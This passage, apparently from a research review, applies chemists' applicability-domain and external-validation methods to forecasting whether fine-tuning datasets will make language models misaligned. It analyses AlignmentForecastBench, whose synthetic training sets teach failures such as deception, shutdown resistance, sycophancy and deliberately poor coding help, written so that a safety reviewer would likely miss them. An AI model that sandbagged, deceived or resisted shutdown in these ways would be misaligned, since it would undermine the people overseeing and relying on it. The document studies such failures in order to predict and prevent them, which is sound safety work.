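Under the OECD framework, assessors judge a prediction's reliability partly by whether someone else can reproduce it, whether it fits what is known about the mechanism, and whether it matches other models' predictions. The most useful check for fine-tuning is probably how well the model has predicted similar substances, especially ones not used to build it. A developer could look up the past runs closest to the planned one and use the prediction errors on those instead of the average over every run in the paper. The framework also allows a prediction for a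 substance formally outside the domain to become more credible if new data show that the model predicts similar substances well, even if the published boundary stays the same.

Even a reliable prediction may not settle the decision. The framework gives the example of a substance with a predicted solubility of 0.09 mg per litre, where the prediction is very uncertain and the rules change at 0.10. Similarly, suppose a company refuses to train any model that would give misaligned answers more than 5% of the time, and its forecasts are typically off by four percentage points. A forecast of 40% is enough for the company to refuse, but with a forecast of 4% the true rate could easily be on either side of the limit.

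### Defining the domain

The OECD guidance illustrates the domain with a family of alcohols. Suppose a chemist knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and finds that they vary linearly with molecular weight. Pentanol belongs to the same family and its weight is between butanol's and hexanol's, so it is inside the domain. Methanol is lighter than any alcohol tested and octanol is heavier, so both are outside, even though they belong to the same family.

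The guidance adopts a formal definition that Netzeva and colleagues published in 2005, in which the domain is the range of structures and responses for which a model's predictions reach a stated level of reliability. A model therefore has no single domain, because a user who tolerates larger errors gets a larger one. The glossary entry *applicability domain*, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), refers only to predictions "considered to be reliable", without specifying how reliable they must be or who decides.

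The same definition works for fine-tuning. Let x be the list of descriptors recorded for a case, such as the size of the target model and the number of training examples. Let f be the forecast and Y the change that someone measures after training. The typical error at x is

r(x) = √E[(Y − f)² | x],

where the average covers all the cases that share the descriptors x, with all their random seeds. For a tolerated error τ, the applicability domain is the set of all x for which r(x) ≤ τ. The average is needed because a single forecast can be right by luck.

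Nobody knows r(x) for a new kind of case, since finding out would mean training the models. So people compute a score s(x) from the descriptors, choose a cutoff t, and treat a case as inside the domain if s(x) ≤ t. Most of these scores measure how much the new case differs from the old ones.

### Similarity and reliability

Chemists have disagreed about whether similarity to the training set defines a model's applicability domain or is only a sign of it. The OECD guidance defines the domain by reliability but determines it by similarity. *Beyond Heuristics*, a 2026 paper on QSAR uncertainty, calls the inference from similarity to reliability reasonable but not guaranteed. The prediction for a familiar compound may be badly wrong because the training data were noisy or because of an activity cliff, where two very similar compounds have very different outcomes. The model may also predict a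 novel compound accurately because it has captured the right mechanism. As an alternative to similarity, the paper proposes conformal prediction, which attaches an error range to each prediction.

Both kinds of mismatch occur in practice. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* tested a model on 209 PFAS, the industrial compounds often called "forever chemicals", and divided them into quarters by similarity to their five nearest neighbours in the training data. The AUROC was 0.737 for the least similar quarter, 0.759 for the most similar, and slightly below both for the two middle quarters, so accuracy barely varied with similarity within this range. The researchers warn against concluding that the model works everywhere, because they held out whole clusters of related compounds, which left no test compounds with very close neighbours in the training data.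 Most of the 20,793 PFAS outside their evaluation set are also less similar to the training data than any compound they evaluated.

The opposite mismatch would arise with a fifth hidden preference taught to Qwen3-14B the way Wang and colleagues taught the first four. The model, recipe and method of making the data would be the same, so it is hard to imagine a more similar case. But the forecasts for those four missed by between 1.8 and 79.6 percentage points. The fifth preference would therefore fall outside a domain defined by reliability, at any tolerance a developer would accept, even though it would be well inside one defined by similarity.

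In *Applicability domain*, Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016) argue that the term covers several questions, rather than taking either side. Applicability is whether the model suits this type of compound, and the model's designer sets the limits. Reliability is whether the prediction is accurate enough for the user's needs. Decidability is whether the result is clear enough to act on. The 2023 framework also checks domain and reliability separately, but it uses the domain check as evidence about reliability.

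This separation also helps with fine-tuning, but a developer wants to know how wrong the forecast might be, so "domain" is better defined here by reliability. Similarity can be used to estimate reliability, but the estimate needs to be checked against real errors each time.

### Measuring distance from past cases

The simplest score uses the range of each descriptor. A case is inside if every descriptor lies between the lowest and highest values among the past cases. *Developing predictive models for µ opioid receptor binding using machine learning* turns this into a distance,

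s(x) = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_p²),

where d_j is how far descriptor j lies outside its range, or zero if it lies within. The weakness of ranges is that they ignore combinations. If researchers have always trained large models at low learning rates and small models at high ones, a large model at a high learning rate is within both ranges, although nobody has tried anything like it. A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the past cases, but it can still enclose empty space. For points arranged in a ring, the hull includes the whole of the empty middle.

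Leverage measures how far a case is from the centre of the past cases, taking account of how the descriptors vary together:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x.

Here X is a table with one row for each past case, one column for each descriptor and an extra column of ones, and x is the new case written in the same form. The leverages of the n past cases add up to p + 1, where p is the number of descriptors, so their average is (p + 1)/n. By convention, chemists use three times this average as a warning value, h* = 3(p + 1)/n. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* is a recent paper that uses it. For the minnow QSAR, with one descriptor and 86 chemicals, the warning value is 0.07. Two of the eight chemicals in the test set have leverages above it, and so do six of the 86 that the line was fitted to.

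Leverage would flag the large model at a high learning rate, because that combination breaks the pattern of the past runs. But leverage measures distance from a single centre, so if researchers have tested a predictor only at 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, a 10-billion-parameter model gets the lowest leverage of all.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by looking only at the closest past cases:

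s(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x₍ᵢ₎‖, for i = 1 to k,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th closest past case and k is often 5. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, set different thresholds for different training compounds, to allow for the uneven spread of the data. Someone also has to decide how to scale the descriptors, for instance whether doubling the model's size counts for as much as doubling the learning rate.

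The choice of description matters even more. Chemists often compare two molecules by the share of structural fragments they have in common, but according to the OECD guidance, the same pair can look alike with one list of fragments and different with another. Similarly, secure and insecure code look nearly identical when compared by word counts, but very different when checked for security holes.

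A density score measures how crowded the past cases are around x. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, place a small bump K of fixed width on each past case and average the bumps:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ), and d(x) = 1 − q(x)/max q,

where max q is the highest density at any past case. The score d is 0 in the most crowded spot and 1 where no past case is near. It can handle separate clusters and the gaps between them, but the researchers warn that it becomes uninformative when there are very many descriptors.

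Measuring distances between a neural network's own internal states avoids the need to choose descriptors, but these distances can be misleading. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) reports them for networks trained on images of skin lesions. In all 13 trained versions, images from a different collection appeared closer to the training data than test images from the original collection did. In one group of versions, the median squared distance was 8.57 for images from the different collection and 13.50 for test images from the original one. A user who relied on this score would have trusted the network more on images from the different collection.

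### Scores that use the predictor itself

Other scores ask how sure the predictor is. One way is to build M versions of the predictor, each from a different random sample of the past cases, and measure how much their forecasts for x disagree:

s(x) = √[Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))²/(M − 1)],

where f̄ is the average forecast. This would be cheap for TuneAhead, since refitting the regression needs no new training runs.

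The versions can agree and still be wrong, because they may all share the same mistake. In the Reagan experiment, the forecasts from four examples and from 256 agreed, and both were far too low. TuneAhead would have a further problem because its regression consists of decision trees, and a tree treats all values above its last dividing point alike. If the largest past dataset had 25,000 examples, the versions would disagree no more about a dataset of a million examples than about one of 25,000.

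A single model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) describes a model that outputs a prediction and a variance. The rank correlation between its estimated uncertainty and its actual errors was 0.70, and most of the largest errors fell outside the applicability domain based on that uncertainty.

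The most direct approach is to train a second model, g(x), on the predictor's errors on held-out cases. A case is inside the domain if g(x) ≤ τ. This estimates r(x) itself, without assuming that similar cases are reliable. But it needs many held-out errors, and in fine-tuning each one requires a training run. The second model also has a limited domain, so its estimate for a very unusual run may be no better than the forecast it is supposed to check. Schultz and colleagues feared that a complex error model would overfit, so they computed the density score and used the held-out errors only to choose its cutoff.

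### How well the scores work

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared eleven scores on five public datasets about house prices, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone and red wine. They sorted the test cases from the best score to the worst and measured coverage, the share of cases they could accept before the average error rose above a set threshold. These are some of the results, in per cent:

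| Score | Average coverage | Worst dataset | Best dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among an ensemble | 62.1 | 47.8 | 74.8 |
| Leverage | 47.9 | 26.7 | 67.6 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 46.1 | 29.6 | 71.6 |
| Cosine distance to near neighbours | 22.9 | 5.2 | 62.3 |

Disagreement did best on average, but on Californian house prices it covered 47.8% of cases, while leverage covered 67.6%. The researchers split each dataset 7 to 3 into training and test cases, so the test cases presumably came from the same population as the training cases. The comparison therefore shows which scores can identify the harder cases within a familiar population, whereas a developer who moves to a new family of models needs a score that can identify cases from outside it.

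Schultz and colleagues came closer to this by holding out whole clusters of similar cases. They tested four types of predictor on each of four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, and counted a prediction as inside the domain if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average. In all 20 combinations of dataset and predictor, the density score gave some indication of which predictions were inside the domain.

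But their cutoffs were less useful than they appear from the summary figures. They chose each cutoff to maximise F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that are good) with recall (the share of good predictions that are accepted). F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations. In seven of the 20, however, recall was 1.00 and precision was no higher than the share of good predictions in the whole test set. Accepting every prediction gives the same result, and F1 can still be fairly high if most predictions are good.

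The score worked much better on groups of cases than on single cases. Schultz and colleagues grouped the cases by density and checked whether each group's typical error was acceptable. In 16 of 20 combinations, the cutoff perfectly separated the acceptable groups from the unacceptable ones. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the cutoff on the same groups may have inflated this result. Still, groups should be somewhat easier to judge than single cases, because a single error is partly luck.

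The density score also recognised unfamiliar materials well. When the training data were steel alloys, it flagged copper and aluminium alloys with almost no mistakes. The boundary was much less clear on a dataset about how atoms diffuse through metals. When 95% of the accepted materials had to come from trustworthy chemical families, only 20% of the materials in those families were accepted.

For fine-tuning, it would be sensible to combine ensemble disagreement with a density or neighbour score, since the first can find difficult cases among familiar ones and the second can find unfamiliar cases. The OECD guidance also recommends combining methods. But neither comparison involved language models, so the scores may well rank differently for them.

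*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, includes 11 of the scores, and most of the formulas would work on any table of numbers. Deciding what the columns of that table should be is much harder than computing the scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has fine-tuned models on insecure code 12 times, with four runs each on models of 3.2, 10 and 32 billion parameters. It fits a straight line that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from one descriptor, x = log₁₀(parameters in billions). The values of x are about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so their mean is 1.0, and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8 × 0.5² = 2.0. With one descriptor, the leverage formula reduces to

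h = 1/12 + (x − 1.0)²/2.0,

and the warning value is 3(1 + 1)/12 = 0.5.

Another model with 32 billion parameters has x = 1.505 and h = 0.083 + 0.128 ≈ 0.21, so it is inside the domain. A model with 100 billion parameters has x = 2.0 and h = 0.083 + 0.500 ≈ 0.58, so it is outside.

The boundary is at about 82 billion parameters, where h reaches 0.5. A model with 70 billion parameters is therefore inside the domain, although it is more than twice as large as any the company has trained. A range check would put the boundary at 32 billion. The data give no reason to prefer either boundary, since the factor of three in the warning value is only a convention.

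A leverage above the warning value also doesn't mean the forecast is wrong. If the straight line holds at every size and the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical error of a forecast is σ√(1 + h). This is 1.10σ at 32 billion parameters and 1.26σ at 100 billion, an increase of only 14%. The main danger is that the line may bend somewhere above 32 billion, and we can't tell from the 12 runs whether it does. The OECD guidance mentions a QSAR for a series of aldehydes that stops working above ten carbon atoms, because the larger molecules harm the organism in a different way.

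Suppose that all 12 runs used the optimizer AdamW, and the company plans to train its next 32-billion-parameter model with plain stochastic gradient descent. The leverage is still 0.21, because x contains only the size of the model. It would also stay the same if the company switched to full fine-tuning, multiplied the learning rate by 100 or replaced the insecure code with poetry.

The other scores would do no better. Ranges, neighbour distances, densities, ensemble disagreement and error models are all calculated from x, so two cases with the same descriptors always get the same score. Even the typical error r(x) is an average over everything the descriptors leave out. For example, if every past run used AdamW, any estimate of r(x) from those runs is an estimate for AdamW.

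### The descriptors a forecast would need

Adding a column for the optimizer, with 0 for AdamW and 1 for anything else, would let a range check flag a run that uses a different optimizer. The column would contain only zeros in the company's 12 runs, so a 1 would fall outside the range. Leverage would be undefined, however, because a column of zeros leaves the matrix X′X without an inverse. *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* uses a similar range check for polymers and rejects any that contain a structural feature absent from the training data.

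Adding one run with the new optimizer makes leverage computable but hardly helps. That run has a leverage of exactly 1, and any later run with the same optimizer has a leverage of at least 1, above the warning value of about 0.69 for two descriptors and 13 runs. These high values are reasonable, since everything the company knows about the new optimizer would come from a single run.

A domain therefore covers only the differences that somebody thought to record. Chemists have the same blind spot. The OECD guidance warns that a chemical with low leverage can still be outside the domain if it contains a toxic group that no training chemical had. But chemists have long lists of such groups, and nobody has an agreed list for fine-tuning. The results so far suggest that it should contain at least these descriptors:

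| Part of the case | Descriptors | Reason to include them |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Number of parameters; model family; type of training it has already had; rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning | Self-prediction beat its baselines at 4 billion parameters but not at 0.5 billion. The New York forecast, which got the direction wrong, started from a rate of 75.8% |
| Candidate dataset | Number of examples; share of each source in a mixture; difference between its responses and the model's own; which model wrote the responses | A blunt model should change more than a flattering one on the same compliments. In subliminal learning, the student is a copy of the teacher's base model |
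| Training recipe | Optimizer; learning rate; number of passes; batch size; full fine-tuning or the rank of the LoRA | Most of the predictors give the same forecast whatever the recipe |

The endpoint is not in the table because it has to match exactly. If the company measures misalignment with different questions, it needs a new predictor, or at least a new set of tests.

TuneAhead partly avoids the need to list everything in advance. Its probe uses the planned settings, so a new optimizer would probably change how the loss falls and how far the weights move, even though none of the 24 numbers identifies the optimizer. Short probes may be the best way to detect changes that nobody thought to record, but they require doing some of the training.

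A longer list also causes problems. The table contains 13 descriptors, which is too many to compute leverage from 12 runs. Keeping the warning value at 0.5 would take 84 runs. Checking ranges instead rejects too many runs. If the 13 descriptors were continuous and independent, a thirteenth run of the same kind as the first 12 would have an 89% chance of falling outside at least one range. Irrelevant descriptors make this worse by excluding runs for differences that have no effect.

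Counting runs also overstates the evidence, because the company's 12 runs cover only three model sizes. Repeating them with new seeds would lower every leverage value without adding a fourth size.

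## Testing a predictor on cases it has never seen

A developer deciding how far to trust a forecast needs to know how large the predictor's errors are on new cases. Its errors on the cases used to build it are a poor guide, because a flexible model can fit those cases almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Chemists therefore distinguish internal validation, which reuses the data a model was built from, from external validation, which tests the finished model on cases not used to build or choose it.

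### Why internal validation is not enough

The usual internal check for a QSAR is leave-one-out cross-validation. A chemist removes one compound, fits the model to the others, predicts the activity of the missing compound, and repeats this for every compound in turn. The summary figure is

q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is the measured activity of compound i, ŷᵢ is the prediction made without it, and ȳ is the average activity. A perfect model has a q² of 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average has a q² of 0. Many chemists took a value above 0.5 as proof that a QSAR would predict well.

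Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, compared q² with accuracy on separate test compounds and found no correlation between the two in any of their datasets. They concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable model, and that only external validation can establish reliability.

Leave-one-out can mislead so badly for at least two reasons. Compounds in a collection tend to come in families, so the missing compound often has close relatives among those that remain. Chemists also try many combinations of descriptors and keep the best, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. *Beware of R2* (Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler, 2015) therefore separates three sets of data: a training set for fitting models, a validation set for comparing them, and a test set for estimating the error of the chosen model. Models aren't fitted directly to the validation set,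 but it stops being independent once someone has used it to choose among them.

Golbraikh and Tropsha also proposed criteria for accepting a QSAR. Its q² should be above 0.5, and the squared correlation between its predictions and the measurements on test compounds should be above 0.6. A straight line through the origin should fit those points almost as well, with a slope close to 1. Alexander and colleagues later showed that bad models can meet all the criteria for test compounds. In one invented example, the predictions correlate perfectly with the measurements, but all of them are off by the same proportion. The typical error is 1.3, although the measured values span only 2.5. Applying the q² formula directly to the test compounds gives the quantity usually called R², which is −1.28 here, so the model is much worse than guessing the average.

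Their own, simpler criteria are an R² above 0.6, computed this way, and a typical error below a tenth of the range of measured values. We can apply the same criteria to the before-training predictors. For the four hidden preferences that Wang and colleagues taught to Qwen3-14B, R² is about −1.2, mostly because of the large errors on Reagan and New York.

R² can also mislead, because it rises when the test cases are more spread out. In another example from *Beware of R2*, adding more extreme cases raises it from 0.49 to 0.79 although the errors stay exactly the same size. A test that mixes harmless datasets with deliberately corrupted ones will inflate a fine-tuning predictor's R² in the same way, so it helps to report the typical error as well.

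Alexander and colleagues make an exception for models used only to rank. Their model of the melting points of ionic liquids had an R² of 0.17 on 154 test compounds, but a rank correlation of 0.66. A chemist could use it to find the liquids that probably melt at the lowest temperatures, but not to predict the temperatures themselves.

The gap between internal and external results also appears in fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on flawed answers in one domain, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the flaw appeared in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains they fitted a straight line,

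Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where the two p's are the rates of flawed answers and Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out rates close to 0 and 100%. With all five models in the fit, R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in their main comparison. When they fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

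Individual models can depart a long way from the common line. When the training data were about extreme sports and the test questions were medical, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. Suppose the unsafe rate on sports questions rises from 50% to 84%, and the medical rate starts at 10%. With a slope of 0.16 the medical rate would rise to about 13%, and with a slope of 0.5 it would rise to about 22%. (The line is not a before-training predictor, because nobody can measure p_trained until the model has been trained.)

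### How the choice of split changes the result

Ideally, a chemist would finish the model first, then make and measure new compounds to test it. Most researchers instead split an existing collection into training and test sets, and how they split it can greatly change the apparent accuracy.

A random split is the easiest test. If a chemist randomly puts 80% of the compounds in the training set, most test compounds will closely resemble a training compound. Sheridan (2013) compared several splits with real predictions of future compounds. Random selection overestimated R², and holding out whole classes of compounds underestimated it. A time split, in which the model learns from earlier compounds and predicts later ones, gave the closest match.

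*SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on 138 drug-discovery projects at Novartis. Later compounds in a project tended to resemble one another more than they resembled earlier ones, because chemists design each batch using what they learned from the last. A random split destroys this pattern and usually gave a higher AUROC than the time split. A split that tests on the compounds with the fewest close relatives was usually harsher than the time split, but in some projects it was more lenient, even where the model predicted later compounds fairly well. A split that looks severe can therefore still overestimate performance on later compounds.

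A predictor's score can depend heavily on how its test cases are chosen. *De Novo Prediction of Drug Targets and Candidates* scores methods for matching drugs to proteins by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.60 with leave-one-out testing, 0.37 when a tenth of the data was held out at a time, and 0.10 on interactions published after the training data. Some of this drop may be because true matches were rarer in the later data, which also lowers the score. How researchers group cases before holding a group out also matters. *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, which covers 8,400 models, found that holding out compounds by their molecular scaffold, the core that related compounds share, was only slightly harder than a random split. Two methods that cluster compounds by overall similarity were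 harder.

Researchers often make several versions of one dataset, so fine-tuning experiments also come in groups of related runs. Suppose each dataset has five versions and a fifth of all runs go into the test set at random. A test run has no related run in the training data only if the other four versions are also in the test set, and the probability of that is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. TuneAhead's main test used this kind of split.

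A fine-tuning case also has at least two parts that can be new, the target model and the candidate dataset. Different splits therefore answer different questions:

| What the test holds out | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Accuracy on gaps between familiar cases | TuneAhead's main test |
| Whole datasets | Accuracy on new data for familiar models | The validation set of Chen and colleagues |
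| Whole models | Accuracy on new models with familiar data | The leave-one-model-out test of Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Datasets and models together | Accuracy when both are new | The 200 random splits of Chen and colleagues |
| Datasets together with the strongest models | Accuracy when both are new and the models are more capable | The main test of Chen and colleagues |

The last row is closest to a time split, because developers usually have results from older, weaker models and want a forecast for a stronger one. But splitting old data can't show what happens once people act on the forecasts. If a company trains only on datasets the predictor rates as safe, dangerous datasets wrongly rated as safe will make up a larger share of the predictor's failures than they did in any test.

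### AlignmentForecastBench

AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, is the most demanding external test of the predictors discussed so far. It covers 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and resisting shutdown, across 17 target models and 32 datasets.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 synthetic examples of one failure in one domain. In one, the assistant makes financial forecasts without admitting any uncertainty. In another, it understates its ability and deliberately gives poor help with code. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 checked that each contained the failure and that a safety reviewer would probably miss it. Six more datasets contain harmless questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections, Dolci and UltraChat. Some of these are clean, and the rest contain 10%, 25% or 50% flawed examples.

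To measure a failure mode, the researchers put 200 multiple-choice questions to the model 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They count a failure as having emerged only if the result passes two gates. The first is a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the rates question by question and must show a rise at p < 0.05. With 200 questions, a rise of about half a percentage point can pass this test, which is too small to matter in practice. The second gate therefore requires the average rise to exceed

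τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model and failure mode. The multiplier K is different for each model. The researchers set it so that, on average, no more than 5% of harmless cases left out of the calculation would count as failures.

The second gate sensibly separates the effect of the flawed content from the general disturbance of fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee that an emerged failure is serious. Excluding the harmless datasets, the rate rose by less than one percentage point in 15% of emerged cases. AUROC stays between 0.79 and 0.83 under stricter definitions, so these cases have little effect on the measured accuracy. But because such small rises count as emergence, a forecast of a 60% probability of emergence doesn't indicate how large the rise would be.

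For the main test, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five models that scored highest on a general index of capability. They trained 27 of the 45 possible model-dataset pairs, which gave 426 test cases, and the failure emerged in 95 of those cases. The forecaster learned from 2,336 cases from the twelve weaker models and 20 other datasets. The researchers used three more datasets, again with the weaker models, as a validation set for design decisions, then added this set to the training data for the final fit. They kept all results from the nine test datasets out of the fitting.

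The test has one small data leak, because the harmless health dataset is in the test set but also helped to set the thresholds τ. Removing it from the threshold calculation changed 8 of the 426 outcomes and moved the AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.799.

The test cases are less varied than you might expect from their number. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat, so there are only four sources, and the synthetic test datasets came from the same procedures as the synthetic training datasets. All the test models except DeepSeek-V3.1 come from developers whose other models are in the training set. For example, GPT-4.1 is one of the five test models, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano are in the training set.

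### The forecaster and its accuracy

The forecaster combines four signals, none of which requires fine-tuning the target model on the candidate dataset:

- The base rate a is how often the failure mode emerged across past runs.
- The coherence score c measures how consistently and deliberately the data push a model towards that failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples, and gives a rating from 0 to 100. The forecaster uses the average of five ratings.
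- The spillover score s is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It reflects the finding that data with one strong flaw often cause many kinds of misbehaviour.
- The starting rate b is how often the target model already picks the misaligned answers.

Logistic regression turns these into a probability p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96a − 0.50c + 2.40s − 0.19b.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. If all four are average, p is about 12%. If the spillover score is one standard deviation above average, the coherence score is usually about as far above its own average, since the two have a correlation of 0.97, and p rises to about 48%. The negative weight on c is an artefact of combining two nearly identical signals. It doesn't mean that data pushing harder towards a failure are less likely to cause it, and the forecaster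 does just as well without c.

On the test cases, the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for the 17 prompted frontier models. An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task reached 0.682. Three frontier models did better, at 0.72 to 0.76, when the prompt included results from weaker models trained on the same data, but those results are available only if someone has already trained the weaker models.

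AUROC measures only the ranking of cases. The Brier score also depends on whether the probabilities are right. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecaster scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206. That is worse than the 0.173 from giving every case the same probability of 22%, the share of cases in which the failure emerged.

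These Brier scores also give an R² for the forecaster of 1 − 0.134/0.173, or about 0.23, so most of the uncertainty about an individual case remains after the forecast. The chemists' threshold of 0.6 would be an unfair standard here, because even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30% always differs from an outcome of 0 or 1.

The injected datasets test whether the forecaster can handle diluted flaws. In the UltraChat family, the share of sycophantic examples ranges from 0 to 50%, and the forecaster's Brier score hardly changes over this range. The test is fair because the whole family was held out, whereas a random split would have put some of its datasets in the training data. But it covers only one flaw in one collection, and the true rate of emergence rose only slightly as the share increased, so the forecaster did not have to track a large change.

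Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 200 random splits, each with new models and new datasets in the test set. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The median is close to the 0.801 of the main test, so moving to stronger models seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers attribute the wide range mainly to particular combinations of model and dataset that depart from the general pattern. They give a standard error of about 0.03 for the main result, but this treats the 426 cases as independent, and many share a model or a dataset. Someone with one new model and a few new datasets should probably expect the wider range seen in the random splits.

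### Choosing a learner for stronger models

Logistic regression, the method chosen to combine the signals, scored an AUROC of 0.79 on the five stronger models, while boosted trees and neural networks scored between 0.74 and 0.77. On the validation set, logistic regression had scored 0.92 and the other methods up to 0.95. Choosing the method with the highest validation score would therefore have produced a worse predictor and overestimated its AUROC by nearly 0.2.

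The reversal probably happened because the validation set contained new datasets but no new models. The starting rate b depends only on the target model and the failure mode, so nearly every value of b in the validation set had already appeared in the training data. A flexible learner could use b to identify the model and failure mode, memorise how readily that model had picked up that failure, and apply this to the new datasets. This wouldn't help with a model that wasn't in the training data. Logistic regression gives b a single weight, so it has little capacity to memorise in this way. The validation set would also have been easier for every learner because one of its three datasets was a version of Dolci, and other versions were in the training data.

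Chen and colleagues avoided the mistake by leaving out one of the twelve training models at a time, fitting each learner to the other eleven, and predicting the results for the missing one. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC, at 0.80, and the others scored between 0.78 and 0.80. The procedure worked because it tested each learner on an unfamiliar model, as the real task does, without using the test set.

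The margin was small, so another learner might have come first with a different set of twelve models. More importantly, leaving out one model at a time removed the flexible learners' false advantage. This test only partly simulates a move to stronger models, because most of the left-out models were neither the weakest nor the strongest of the twelve. A closer simulation would fit the learner to the weakest few models, test it on the next model up in strength, add that model to the training data and repeat.

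The same reasoning applies to other changes. A company that expects to switch optimizers should choose its predictor by holding out one optimizer at a time, even if this leaves few tests. A large validation set that contains only the old optimizer would favour whichever predictor has memorised the most about that optimizer.

### What an AUROC of 0.801 supports

A single AUROC over all the test cases mixes several kinds of comparison. Some failure modes emerge much more often than others, so a forecaster can score well by knowing only which ones are common. The base rate on its own reaches an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the prompted frontier models. But a failure mode's base rate is the same for every dataset, so its AUROC within a single failure mode is exactly 0.5, and a developer can't use it to judge which of two datasets is more likely to make a model deceptive.

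The full forecaster reaches 0.792 within a failure mode, which is much better evidence that reading the data helps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signals from the data provide all the discrimination within a failure mode. This is slightly overstated, because the base rate and the starting rate together reach 0.700 without anyone reading the data, apparently because they reflect differences between target models.

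A developer usually wants to compare several datasets for their risk of causing a particular failure in one target model. The base rate and the starting rate are then the same for every dataset, so the ranking depends only on the AI reader's scores. Neither the overall AUROC nor the average within failure modes measures how accurate that ranking is. The main test also has only five or six datasets per model on average, so any estimate from it would be rough.

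The forecaster is also limited because three of its four signals do not depend on the target model. For a given dataset and failure mode, the forecasts for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B can differ only through the starting rate. Raising that rate by one standard deviation only lowers a 12% forecast to about 10%, and the effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for many cases sharing a dataset. Chen and colleagues accept that the forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

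The forecaster has almost no information about the model, which limits its accuracy because models respond differently to the same data. The researchers attributed 8% of the variation in outcomes across the training cases to the failure mode, 33% to the dataset and 19% to the model. The remaining 40% came from noise and from models responding differently to the same dataset. The forecaster can capture little of the 19% or the 40%. The test on five new models therefore shows that a dataset's hazard carries over reasonably well to new models on average, but not that the forecaster can recognise a model that will respond unusually.

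Chen and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help clean a dataset. They used the forecaster to identify the failure modes that fine-tuning on 1,000 UltraChat conversations was most likely to worsen, then used a classifier to remove 244 conversations based on those failure modes. For all four target models, fine-tuning on the remaining 756 conversations increased misalignment on the multiple-choice tests less than fine-tuning on the full set. The average increase fell from 2.05 to 0.92 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B, but the reduction was less than 0.3 points on the other three models. On GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better than using the classifier.

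An AI auditor then tried to draw out bad behaviour from GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations of up to 30 turns, and a judge scored how concerning the model's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average score over 1,500 audits was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data. The difference of 0.04 between the two trained models is indistinguishable from zero.

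The audit is weak evidence against the forecasts, since ordinary UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove. It also tested removing individual conversations, while the forecaster rates whole datasets. When 10% of the data were sycophantic business advice, cleaning reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron-3 Super, but these figures also come from the multiple-choice tests. Nobody has yet shown that the forecasts predict how a model will behave in a long conversation, so a developer who cares about that would need to test the forecaster on long conversations.

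### Conditions that remain untested

All the datasets in the benchmark have about 1,000 examples. With a dataset of 200,000, the AI auditor could still sample 200 and estimate the share of flawed examples about as well as before, because precision depends mainly on sample size. But a flaw in 1% of the data would mean 2,000 flawed examples instead of 10. The forecaster has no input for dataset size, so it can't account for any effect of the extra examples. The sample would also usually miss a flaw found in one example out of a thousand, although the auditor can search for suspicious words.

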